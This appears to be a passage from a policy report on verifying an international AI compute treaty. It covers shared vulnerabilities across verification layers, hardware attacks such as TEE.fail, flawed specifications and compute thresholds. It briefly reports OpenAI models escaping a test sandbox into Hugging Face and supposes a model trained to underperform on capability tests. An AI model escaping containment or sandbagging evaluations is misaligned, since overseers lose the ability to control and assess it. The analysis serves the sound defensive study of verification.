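Most of the overlap is between systems from the same family, which reuse each other's code. About a third of the 55 possible pairs shared no flaws. Across all 11 systems, 130 flaws affected exactly two, 43 affected three, and only seven affected four or more. The totals imply 555 different flaws, about a third of which affected more than one system. The most widespread, found in six systems from two families, let an attacker disrupt a machine by abusing how it handled internet connections.

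Locking down the servers removed an average of 76% of the shared flaws, which suggests that State B should strip its devices of everything they don't need. Garcia and colleagues also looked for the best group of four systems, and they most often arrived at OpenBSD, Debian, Solaris and Windows 2003. Even in that group, only one of the six pairs had no shared flaws, and the others had between one and six each.

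These are very good results for protection against accidents. But three shared flaws can be as useful to an attacker as 85 if the attacker finds one of them before anyone else does. Whether any shared flaw exists therefore matters more than how many there are, and a public database cannot show that none exist. It omits any flaw that nobody has found and any that a government has found and kept secret. Garcia and colleagues list further problems. A report may name two systems although nobody confirmed the flaw in both, or leave out a third system that also has it. Researchers study popular systems more closely, so flaws in the others may go unreported. Even a real shared flaw may require a separate attack for each system.

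They therefore call their results prima facie evidence for diversity. They also cite a less encouraging count by Rajnovic, who found that 21% of the 2,356 vulnerabilities a US government-backed team published between 2000 and 2010 affected more than one vendor. That count covers all kinds of software, including applications that a locked-down server would not have.

### Variants built so that one attack cannot defeat both

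In *N-Variant Systems* (2006), Cox, Evans and colleagues at the University of Virginia automatically made two variants of one program. They chose the difference between the variants to try to guarantee that no single input from certain classes of attack could compromise both. N-version programming, which group member John Knight had tested twenty years earlier, relies instead on separate teams making different mistakes.

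One class of attack makes a program use a memory address that the attacker supplies. To stop these attacks, Cox and colleagues ran two variants of a program, one using only addresses that begin with 0 and the other only addresses that begin with 1. Every input goes to both variants. Any address the attacker supplies is invalid in one of them, which stops with an error, and a monitor then halts the other before any output leaves the system. This works even if the attacker knows the entire design, whereas similar defenses often depend on a secret arrangement of memory that an attacker might steal or guess.

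The guarantee requires two properties. The variants must stay in equivalent states on legitimate inputs, and any input of the chosen class that compromises one variant must push another into a state that triggers the monitor's alarm. Cox and colleagues consider a complete proof of the first property impractical for real software, so they combined informal arguments with runtime checks.

Many attacks and faults fall outside the class. An attack can use a relative position in memory instead of an absolute address. It can target the monitor or the operating system, which both variants share. An attacker might also put the variants into different states first, so that only one is vulnerable when the decisive input arrives. And since both variants come from the same source code, a wrong formula such as the circle mistake would be in both, and they would agree on the wrong answer. *Security through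 Redundant Data Diversity*, later work by Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, extended the method to a class of attacks that corrupt data. But Galois' *Protecting Applications with Automated Software Diversity* warns that combining several kinds of variation can accidentally cancel the protection.

Cox and colleagues also considered running the variants on two different types of processor, but decided against it because they would have had to prove that no malicious string of bits works on both. Such strings may be rare, but the winner of a 1984 programming contest wrote a program in raw machine code that ran on two different types of computer. State B would face the same difficulty if it bought chips from two manufacturers and claimed that no attack could work on both.

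Random variation is easier to produce but gives no guarantee. Coffman and Gearhart compiled 100 randomly varied versions of a set of standard programs and compared them in groups of up to 16. With all but one of the techniques they tested, fewer than 5% of the code fragments that attackers commonly reuse stayed in the same place across every version in the larger groups. But many attacks need only 10 to 20 fragments, so even that small share might be enough.

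State B could use constructed variants for the software that analyzes its readings. Doing the same with whole verification layers would require a property that every violation must have. Limited computing capacity might provide one, because an undeclared run either uses chips that would otherwise be idle, which increases power use, or takes time from declared work, which then finishes late or not at all. A power meter would detect the extra power use, and a strict check of declared work would detect late or missing results. Measurement error would still allow some violations to go undetected, and State A could hide others by exaggerating how much computing its declared work needs.

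Cox and colleagues count it as a success when an attack that could have corrupted a system merely shuts it down. But State B can't monitor State A with a verifier that has shut down. Unless a shutdown also pauses State A's computing or brings in an inspector, State A could cause one on purpose and do its forbidden training while the verifier is down.

### AI makes searching cheaper for both sides

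In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. OpenBSD, which belonged to Garcia and colleagues' best group of four, therefore contained the flaw for most of the period they studied. Their counts could not include it because nobody had reported it.

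If a usable flaw in each of State B's three layers cost $20,000 instead of $10 million, defeating all of them would cost $60,000, and adding a fourth layer would hardly deter anyone. That comparison exaggerates the change, since finding a flaw does not by itself produce a working attack and OpenBSD's code is public. But the model can also help turn flaws into attacks. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that their greatest concern was the model's ability to combine partial attacks into complete ones. Carlini and colleagues report that in one case it combined four vulnerabilities to get through two layers of protection around a web browser. State A would need the same ability to defeat several layers that each have a different flaw.

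The best-known measurement of this ability is less relevant to layered systems. Mythos Preview turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 72% of 250 trials, compared with under 1% for an earlier model, but the test removed the browser's outer layers of defense, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and criticizes Anthropic for withholding details. The UK's AI Security Institute found an improvement over earlier models in its own tests, as OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* relays. If Schneier is right, State A could choose from several suitable models, so the dispute should not reassure State B much.

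Defenders can use the same tools, and can start before a device goes into service. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in roughly the first month, and several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. State B could search each layer separately and, whenever it found a flaw, check whether the same idea worked against the other layers. It could also have an AI model generate false records and see whether any got past both programs. State A could no longer use any overlap that State B fixed. Carlini and colleagues expect that attackers may benefit more at first, but that defenders will benefit more in the long run because they can remove flaws before releasing their software.

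So far, developers have fixed far fewer flaws than have been found. By late May, they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws in open-source software that Anthropic had reported to them. About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted fixes for only 0.8% of all findings, and fewer than 10% had reached the affected software's maintainers. Much of the delay comes from having people check each finding and relying on volunteers to repair the code. Companies using another Anthropic model to fix their own software patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. State B would likewise be fixing its own software, though each change might need State A's approval and a new inspection. Flaws in components that several vendors share would be harder to fix.

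A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that nothing is there. Fort reports that AISLE's system found new vulnerabilities in code that Mythos had already searched, including in FreeBSD, though Fort works for AISLE, a competitor with an interest in the comparison. State B should therefore search with several different tools and keep searching after the devices are in use, since State A might have a better tool.

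## What do products from different vendors share?

Products from different vendors can contain the same flaw, because vendors copy published code, buy firmware from the same suppliers and try to please the same customers. State B could order its network taps from one company and its power meters from another and still get the same flaw in both. Researchers have found shared flaws at nearly every level of a computer, from the tools that build software to the way processors encrypt memory.

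### Tools, libraries, keys and firmware

A compiler turns the code programmers write into a program a computer can run, so an altered compiler can change a program without leaving a trace in its source code. In 2015, altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, spread through Chinese file-sharing sites and added malicious code to the apps developers built with them. About six months after the first altered copies appeared, security companies found the malicious code in the messaging app WeChat and thousands of other apps from unrelated developers.

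A library is ready-made code that many products include. In 2017, a team led from Masaryk University found that a library from the German chipmaker Infineon generated encryption keys that were much easier to break than they should have been. The library ran inside security chips used in several brands of laptop and in Estonia's national identity cards. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 cards. Infineon had shipped the flawed library since at least 2012, in chips that had passed official security certification.

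Companies can also share a secret key by accident. In 2024, the security company Binarly found that hundreds of computer models used test keys to decide what software was allowed to start. The keys came from the firmware supplier AMI, which had marked them with warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST" and expected manufacturers to replace them. Acer, Dell, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro were among the companies that had shipped products with the test keys still in place, in some cases since 2012. At least one private key had leaked, so anyone who found it could approve malicious software on the affected machines. State A's chip logs depend on the same kind of startup check.

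AMI also sells the firmware for a small computer, built into many servers, that lets an administrator control the server remotely. The security company Eclypsium reported flaws in this firmware in 2022 and counted 15 manufacturers that used it. They included Dell and Nvidia from the US and Huawei and Inspur from China, so buying one server from each country would not have avoided the flaws.

### Reference code for security chips

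A standards body publishes reference code so that others will copy it, and any flaws spread with the code. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, publishes such code for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores keys and can attest to what software a computer has started. *Vulnerabilities in the TPM 2.0 reference implementation code*, by the French security company Quarkslab, describes two flaws the company found in that code. The flaws affected every virtualization product Quarkslab tested, including those from Microsoft and VMware, and they also affected a Nuvoton hardware chip that Lenovo used. Google Cloud's virtual TPM relied on the faulty code too, through an IBM version extracted automatically from the published standard.

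CERT/CC's *TCG TPM2.0 implementations vulnerable to memory corruption* warns that an attacker with access to a vulnerable TPM could read or overwrite protected data such as keys, and might be able to run code inside the module without the rest of the machine noticing. CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University center that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published the warning in February 2023. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-1017* (2023) lists revision 1.16, which dates from October 2014, among the vulnerable versions, so the code had been public for more than eight years.

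One of the two flaws, which made a TPM read two bytes it should not have, affected products differently. In VMware's product, those bytes could hold data left over from an earlier command, while Microsoft's product had already replaced them with zeros. Differences in the surrounding code can therefore protect one vendor's product from a fault it shares with another's. Similarly, two of the students' interceptor programs could contain the same mistake and fail on different inputs.

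The Trusted Computing Group fixed the code, but a later revision from March 2024 contained a similar flaw. CERT/CC's *Out-of-Bounds read vulnerability in TCG TPM2.0 reference implementation* (2025) lists eight organizations as affected, including the chipmakers AMD, Infineon and Qualcomm. Absolute Software and eCosCentric were unaffected because their products did not use the faulty function.

### The memory encryption that Intel and AMD chose

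Intel and AMD compete and design their processors separately, but in 2025 researchers used one approach to defeat the trusted execution environments of both. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that the attack took less than $1,000 of equipment and that it affects nearly all commercially available server processors with such environments. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which State A would have in its own data center.

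Both companies encrypt protected data before it leaves the processor for the memory chips, and both use a deterministic method, so the same data, at the same address and under the same key, always produces the same encrypted text. Someone who watches the memory can therefore see when a value repeats, which reveals something about the data even without the key. An earlier Intel design for personal computers hid repetitions by mixing in a value that changed with every write. But that design could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel wanted to support a terabyte on servers. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that Intel also abandoned it partly because it slowed the computer down.

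The two companies could have arrived at the same weakness without copying each other. Both were selling to customers who wanted large, fast memory, which deterministic encryption made easier to provide. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, protecting a terabyte of memory from someone with physical access to the server is a hard demand for any processor designer.

The demonstrated damage was worse for Intel. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with all security updates installed, which let them make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. Sakurai explains that the key is exposed because Intel's design keeps it in main memory. On AMD's newest server processors, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a program running inside a protected area. This breaks the promised confidentiality, but it is not the same as forging AMD's attestation.

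Nvidia's attestation also failed, although nobody had broken an Nvidia chip. The software that Chuang and colleagues tested relied on an attestation from the main processor to verify the computer that held the Nvidia GPU. Once they could forge that attestation, they could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and run AI work without protection. State B would have received valid signatures from two companies but no evidence about the machine that did the work.

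Neither Intel nor AMD had promised to stop this kind of physical attack. Intel (2026) says its memory encryption gives partial confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection if they replay old data. The encryption keeps data secret from someone who sees the encrypted memory once, as after a theft, but not from someone who watches it change. Many buyers had relied on protection that the companies did not offer. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that accept any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is and whoever owns it.

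Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) still treats such attacks as out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. AMD does sometimes make exceptions. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates released in December 2025 against a different physical attack that was also out of scope. But Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can fix the memory encryption in its current processors, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic in 2026 to wait for new hardware that fixes it.

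The industry has instead begun to certify who controls each machine. AMD can supply a cloud provider with a key that ties attestations to that provider. Intel has developed a signed statement that a machine belongs to a named owner, and *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposed a standard format for it in July. Sakurai's own system does the same for Intel, AMD and Arm designs and adds only about five milliseconds to a check.

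These measures do little for a treaty because they assume that the owner is trustworthy and keeps attackers away from the machine. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the owner's computers. In the running example, the owner is State A, so the certificate would only confirm that the chip is in the hands of the party with the most reason to attack it. State B would need physical safeguards of its own, such as the tamper-evident enclosures that Baker and colleagues describe, which inspectors would open at random.

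Using a second processor vendor does help against some flaws. In 2026, researchers found a flaw that let a malicious cloud operator read protected memory and forge attestation reports on AMD machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. The flaw was in AMD's own technology for connecting the parts of its processors, which Intel does not use. If State B had built one verification device on each company's processors, this flaw would have compromised only one of them, but the weakness in memory encryption could have compromised both.

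### Open roots of trust

A root of trust is the part of a device that holds its secret keys and checks the first software to run. Everything else the device attests to depends on it. Two well-known designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, are open for anyone to inspect. Google and partners announced OpenTitan in 2019, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began Caliptra for data-center chips in 2022. Some proposals for AI verification put a separate "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip to monitor its instructions and data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the designers of one such processor recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for it, and warns that the processor would be a single point of failure.

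The main argument for an open design is that more people can look for its flaws. An expert told Baker and colleagues that one hardware security laboratory does about 90% of its attack testing on open systems, because they are easier to study and their developers are more willing to make changes. Makers of closed chips seldom invite outside laboratories to test them. Rival states would also want to examine each other's devices, so Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open designs for taps and sensors. This reduces the risk of a hidden spying function, but it also gives every party's devices the same faults.

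How much better would a shared design have to be? Suppose each of three separate roots of trust has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that State A can use, and public review has reduced that chance to 1% for one open design.

| | Three separate designs | One open design in all three layers |
|---|---|---|
| A particular layer is defeated | 5% | 1% |
| At least one layer is defeated | 14% | 1% |
| All three layers are defeated | 0.01% | 1% |

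If only one layer can detect a particular violation, State B is better off with the open design. If all three can detect it, the separate designs are much safer, although the 0.01% figure assumes their flaws are independent. The TPM cases cast doubt on that assumption. They also cast doubt on the 1%, because the TPM reference code was public for years before anyone reported the flaws.

State B could use Caliptra in one layer and OpenTitan in another, but Caliptra takes some of its circuits from OpenTitan, including parts of its random-number generator. A fault in these shared parts could weaken the keys of both, as a fault in Infineon's library did for the products that used it. Such a fault might be permanent in finished chips, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion.

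### Shared parts of the six layers

Even if each of Baker and colleagues' six layers could do the whole job alone, one component can still serve several of them. In the running example, where the third layer combines power meters with re-runs of declared training, a single flaw could affect the layers as follows:

| Flaw | Chip logs | Network taps | Re-runs | Power meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A extracts its chips' attestation keys | Fail | Work | Work | Work |
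| The trusted analysis computers give false results | Work | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| State A can make two sets of data with the same hash | Fail | Fail | Fail | Work |
| Every device has the same faulty root of trust | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The checks on code and data accept disguised training | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The trusted analysis computers, which process the readings from both taps and meters, are the most visible shared part. State B might want them to contain the same model of AI chip as State A's data center, so that re-runs give comparable results. A backdoor in that chip could defeat both the re-runs and the chip logs. Baker and colleagues suggest having State A convert its code to run on State B's hardware. Imitating the chip in software is another option, but one expert they interviewed put the cost at about 10,000 times that of using the real chip.

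Hashes are used in several places because they are short and convenient, so a weak hash function would do damage in each of them. The taps record hashes of the traffic, digital signatures normally cover a hash of the record they protect, and State A could declare its training data by hash. If State A could prepare two sets of data with the same hash, it could train on the forbidden set and later show the permitted one. The power readings would still be correct, as long as the meters did not protect their records with the same hash function.

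The checks on code and data are harder to replace. Chip logs can show that State A ran exactly the program it declared, the taps can match the program's traffic, and a re-run can reproduce its result. None of this helps if the declared program contains forbidden training that State B does not recognize. Baker and colleagues list this problem separately for different layers. In one, it is recognizing disguised code, and in another, it is detecting data that would fool a re-run. State B would probably give both tasks to the same experts, with the same tools. A mistake in the agreed rules would also affect every layer.

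Some layers depend on others. Network taps between chips can read the traffic only if it is unencrypted or if State A hands over the key. If State A's chips supply that key, a flaw in their security features might let State A give the taps a false one. The remaining physical parts may also come from the same manufacturer, since only a few companies can make advanced chips.

A shared part must be far more reliable than the layers that need it. Suppose again that three layers each miss 10% of violations independently, but that there is a 2% chance that State A can defeat a part they all use. The probability that all three miss a violation is then

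0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ = 0.021,

or 2.1%, which is 21 times the 0.1% that State B would calculate from the layers alone. To keep the shared part from more than doubling that 0.1%, State B would have to reduce the 2% to about 0.1%, a hundredth of the miss rate of a single layer.

The three personnel layers share a workforce, so whistleblowers, interviews and human spies can all fail together if State A confines a violation to a few loyal people. To protect other secrets, Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow, agreed set of questions, similar to those that whistleblowers may answer, so a violation outside those limits could escape both. National intelligence depends less on the workforce, because intercepted messages and cyber operations can reveal what no employee is willing to report.

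The two halves of the proposal have much less in common. An engineer can still report a secret training run if a hash function is broken, and power readings do not depend on whether engineers are loyal. State B would therefore gain more from adding a working whistleblower program to its three technical layers than from adding a fourth device that sends its data to the same computers.

### What a component inventory can reveal

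State B could look for shared parts by asking each vendor for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components with their versions and suppliers. The US government began promoting these lists for its own purchases in 2021. State B could then compare the lists for its taps, meters and analysis computers, and investigate every component that appears on more than one.

Such a list would have worked best for AMI's server-management firmware, because it is a named product with a version number. It might have missed Infineon's library, because a laptop maker's list may include the security chip but not the code inside it. The TPM flaw of 2025 showed the same gap. Insyde, which supplies startup firmware to computer makers, told CERT/CC that its own code was safe but that it could not say the same of systems whose TPM code came from the chip supplier. By October 2025, nearly five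 months after publication, CERT/CC still listed 75 of 92 vendors as "unknown", including Intel, Nvidia and Huawei. Some of them may have known the answer and not sent it, but a buyer could not have learned from CERT/CC's list whether their products were affected.

An inventory can also overstate how much two products share. Both may list the same library even though only one uses its faulty function. If their entries match, State B would still need to find out whether one input could make both products fail.

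Several of the most damaging things that vendors shared are not components. A standard inventory would not have listed AMI's test keys or the altered copies of Xcode. It might have named the encryption method that Intel and AMD use, but it would not have shown that the method leaves repetitions visible to anyone with access to the memory. It also would not show that two suppliers had used the same AI model to write their code or the same outside laboratory to test it.

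State B should therefore ask for a wider inventory that also covers chips, their firmware, compilers, signing keys, cryptographic methods, reference designs and testers. It should ask what each supplier excludes from its security promises, since Intel and AMD had documented the limits of their memory encryption before the 2025 attacks. It should also check the answers against the devices themselves. Manufacturers had shipped the test keys for twelve years before Binarly found them by scanning a large collection of firmware.

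## What if every layer checks the wrong thing?

A component inventory would not list the treaty either, although every supplier works from it. If the treaty contains a mistake, suppliers who follow it carefully will build the mistake into the chip logs, the network taps and the power meters. The three layers will then produce the same result, and State B may conclude that nothing is wrong.

Matching verdicts are evidence only against mistakes that the layers do not share. Suppose the layers agree on 99% of training runs whether the rule is right or wrong. Another matching verdict then leaves State B as unsure about the rule as before. It does make a coding slip or a broken meter less likely, and State B could easily mistake that for evidence that the rule is right.

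### Ambiguous, wrong and outdated rules

A rule is ambiguous if competent people can read it in different ways. For example, a limit in "FLOPs" can mean a total number of operations or a number of operations per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the US think tank CSIS, expands the abbreviation as operations per second when describing the thresholds in US bills, but a threshold such as California's is a total.

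Even "a total of 10^24 operations" is ambiguous. AI chips can work with 16-bit numbers or with 8-bit ones, which are less precise but faster to process. Suppose State A trains a model with 1.6 × 10^24 8-bit operations. If the taps' supplier counts each of them as one operation, the taps will indicate a violation. If the meters' supplier counts each as half a 16-bit operation, the meters' total will be 0.8 × 10^24, within the limit. The right conversion isn't obvious. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov puts the speed advantage of 8-bit numbers at 4.4 times on Nvidia's Rubin chips, compared with the usual two times on older ones.

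Separate development helps with ambiguity only if the two suppliers choose different readings, since the resulting disagreement between the taps and the meters would lead State B to the unclear sentence.

A wrong rule never expressed what its drafters wanted. For example, they might have meant to limit all the computing that goes into a model but written a limit for each training run. An outdated rule worked at first but stopped working when circumstances changed. In both cases, every supplier can implement the rule perfectly and still check the wrong thing, so making the suppliers more diverse would not help State B.

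### A published mistake in zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs are a technical example. Many started out as exchanges in which the prover commits to some values, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover has to give an answer that fits both. Someone with a false claim could do this only by guessing the challenge in advance.

The Fiat–Shamir method lets the prover produce a proof without exchanging messages with the verifier. The prover hashes its own messages and uses the result as the challenge. Because nobody can predict the output of a good hash, the prover cannot steer the challenge. Anyone can check the finished proof later, which would suit a treaty because State B could do so without State A's cooperation. But the hash has to cover everything the prover was free to choose, including the claim itself. If a value is missing from the hash, the prover can still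 change it after learning the challenge.

*Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2018) introduced a popular proof system, but its description of the hash omitted values that belong in it. Miller (2022) reported in *The Frozen Heart vulnerability in Bulletproofs* that separate teams had implemented the description as published, so their software could accept proofs of false claims. Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) surveyed open-source proof software for *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* and found 36 implementations that hashed too little. In one of them, the flaw could have let an attacker create unlimited currency. The 36 implementations covered 12 proof systems, so one faulty paper cannot explain them all. Other developers presumably worked from incomplete descriptions or did not know what the hash had to include.

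Comparing two of these programs would not have exposed their shared omission, because both accept every honest proof and the same false ones. A program with the correct hash would have disagreed with them, but it would have rejected even honest proofs from the faulty software, because it calculates a different challenge. In a majority vote, two programs with the omission would defeat one correct program, and the disagreement would probably be reported as a bug in the correct one.

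A correct description may not be enough either. The usual security argument for Fiat–Shamir treats the hash function as if it gave random answers, which no real hash function does. Cryptographers already knew of proof systems for which this argument fails, but those systems had been designed to fail. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that it also fails for a standard proof system used in practice. For any hash function, a prover can rewrite a program so that it behaves exactly as before but the verifier can be made to accept a proof of a false output. The attack requires the prover to have some control over how the program is written, which State A would have if it supplied the program for its own declared training.

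### Is the specification to blame?

Software engineers disagree about how many shared errors come from the specification. Knight and Leveson traced none of the shared errors in their experiment to specification faults, but they had gone to unusual lengths to remove such faults beforehand. Their result shows that programmers can make the same mistakes from a clear specification, not that specifications are usually harmless. In the NASA experiment, an unclear specification led to the same problem in 15 of 20 programs.

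In the introduction to their 2026 repetition, Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis of the code supports a narrower claim. The largest group of failures came from the circle mistake, even though the specification is clear that the three points must fit inside a circle. Several other conditions failed because of ordinary programming errors, such as measuring the distance to a line segment instead of the whole line.

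Only two of the 15 conditions involved an ambiguity. Both concern the angle formed by three points, which a program can measure on the inside (between 0 and 180 degrees) or around the outside. The two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification requires a comparison that treats nearly equal numbers as equal. The tolerance depends on the size of the numbers, so the readings can give different answers very close to the threshold. The reference program measures the inside angle, and some programs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed because they measured the outside angle. If the reference program had measured the outside angle too, those programs might have passed and the ones that measured the inside angle might have failed.

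Part of the dispute is therefore about what makes a specification faulty. If misleading many people is enough, the circle condition is faulty, but if the text has to be unclear or wrong, only the angle conditions are. The narrower definition is more useful to State B, because rewriting the text would settle the angle question, while the circle condition requires programmers who know the geometry.

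Neither experiment could have detected a wrong rule in its specification. Knight and Leveson, like Ron and colleagues, counted a program as correct if it matched a reference program written from the same specification. If the specification had required launching interceptors at friendly aircraft, a program that did so every time would have passed every test.

### A limit that every layer can confirm

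Baker and colleagues left the choice of rule to others. They note that even if a verifier is sure that a model's training stayed under a given number of operations, establishing whether that limit addresses the danger takes a separate analysis.

Limits on training compute are attractive because people can count operations before anyone knows what a model can do. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most capable AI models, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some of the most capable models anywhere, were trained with fewer operations than that.

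According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute could miss capable models if used alone. McCandlish also said that, because the rules relied on this threshold, they did not cover an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* confirms that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

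The treaty in the running example has a much lower limit, 10^24 operations, but the same thing can happen to it. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes how better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing. Suppose that when the two states sign, a model dangerous enough to worry them takes 10^26 operations to train, a hundred times the limit. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, it reaches the limit after ln(100) / ln(r) years:

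| The computing needed falls each year by a factor of | Years until a dangerous model fits under the limit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 |

After that, State A can train such a model with, say, 9 × 10^23 operations and declare it truthfully. The chip logs show the declared job, the taps match its traffic, and the power use fits a run of that size. All three layers report correctly that State A has complied. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a run of this size would still need approval, but none of the three layers would give State B a reason to refuse.

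Adding more layers would hardly help. Suppose that 20% of dangerous models comply with the limit, and that each layer independently misses 10% of those that exceed it. One layer misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, of dangerous models. Three layers miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 20.1%, and further layers could never bring the figure below 20%.

backslashN took Kaplan's figures as really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing, and suggested that unmonitored computing may soon be enough to build dangerous models. Nesov was less alarmed. Kaplan's statement covers only most Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. With those methods, matching it would still take 10^26 operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit. These are an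 outsider's estimates. In the table, they would put State B in the first year after signing rather than the last.

Scher and colleagues anticipated the problem. Their draft would also restrict dangerous AI research, including research that makes the agreement harder to verify. But a better algorithm can start as an idea on a whiteboard, where taps and meters can't record it. State B would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies to enforce these research restrictions.

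### Distillation and split training runs

A developer can also use less computing through distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger model's outputs. If State A trained a very large model before the treaty took effect, it could distill much of that model's ability into a new one with a run far below the limit. Should the treaty count only the new run, or also the computing used to train the older model? Nesov suspects that some Claude models were made partly through distillation.

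Splitting a training run raises the same question. State A could train a model with 4 × 10^23 operations, declare it finished, and then continue training it in two more runs of the same size. Each run would stay below the limit, but the model would receive 1.2 × 10^24 operations in total, which is above it. State B's layers would measure every run correctly, yet whether the total violates the treaty depends on how the treaty defines a training run.

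California's legislators have dealt with parts of this. SB 1047, an earlier bill that never became law, had a separate test for models made by further training an existing large model. Under the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a state agency would have set the threshold for further training that cost over $10 million. SB 53 counts a developer's later training toward a model's total, which closes the loophole for a single developer that splits its training into several runs. Distillation is harder to cover, because the stronger model may belong to someone else and the two models need not share any weights.

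### Two ways to write a better rule

State B could have two groups write separate specifications, telling each group only the purpose of the treaty and letting it work out its own technical rule. In *A Specification-Oriented Multi-Version Software Experiment* (1983), Kelly and Avizienis tried something similar with programs written from specifications in three languages, one of them mathematical. Using several specifications can expose an error in one of them, but all three described the same requirements, so a mistake in the requirements would have affected every program.

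People who draft separately may also end up with the same ideas. CSIS finds that US bills often use a high training threshold inspired by a single source, President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, but it is also based on the number of training operations. Two groups of treaty drafters would read the same literature, and they might well choose to measure the same quantity but set different limits. They would also start from the same statement of purpose.

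Formal specification removes ambiguity by writing a rule in a mathematical language, precisely enough that a computer can check whether a program satisfies it. For instance, a formal treaty rule would have to state how to count 8-bit operations. But every layer would then depend on whichever answer the drafters chose.

Whether formal methods catch a wrong rule depends on what the experts try to prove. If they had proved only that a program matched the description in *Bulletproofs*, they would have certified the omission, whereas a failed attempt to prove soundness would have exposed it. Soundness has an exact definition, so cryptographers can check a specification against its purpose, at least as far as their assumptions about hash functions hold. Nobody has an exact definition of dangerous AI, so a formal treaty rule would leave the most important gap, between the limit and the danger, to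 human judgment.

### Checking the purpose in more than one way

State B's three layers have functional diversity in one sense, because they measure different physical quantities, but they all compare their measurements with the same limit. A reactor's protection system is more diverse when it has separate limits for temperature and pressure. If engineers set the temperature limit too high, the system may still shut the reactor down when the pressure exceeds its limit.

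For AI, a second rule could cover what the finished model can do. In the earlier calculation, three layers that enforced one limit missed 20.1% of dangerous models. Suppose State B keeps only one layer, which misses 28%, and adds a capability test that misses half of all dangerous models, independently of the layer. Together they miss 0.28 × 0.5, or 14%. A mediocre check of a different rule can therefore catch more dangerous models than two more good checks of the same rule. The assumption of independence is generous, though, because State A could train a model to do badly on tests, and testers might not think to examine a small, efficient model closely.

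OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another quantity, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A limit on loss would cover a model that improved through an efficient algorithm, which a limit on operations misses. But Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Lorica also relays Anthropic's concern that a limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

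The two limits have different gaps, which is what State B needs from functional diversity. A large reinforcement-learning run would escape the limit on loss but count toward the limit on operations. An efficient first stage of training would do the opposite. A model that gained its abilities through efficient reinforcement learning could escape both limits.

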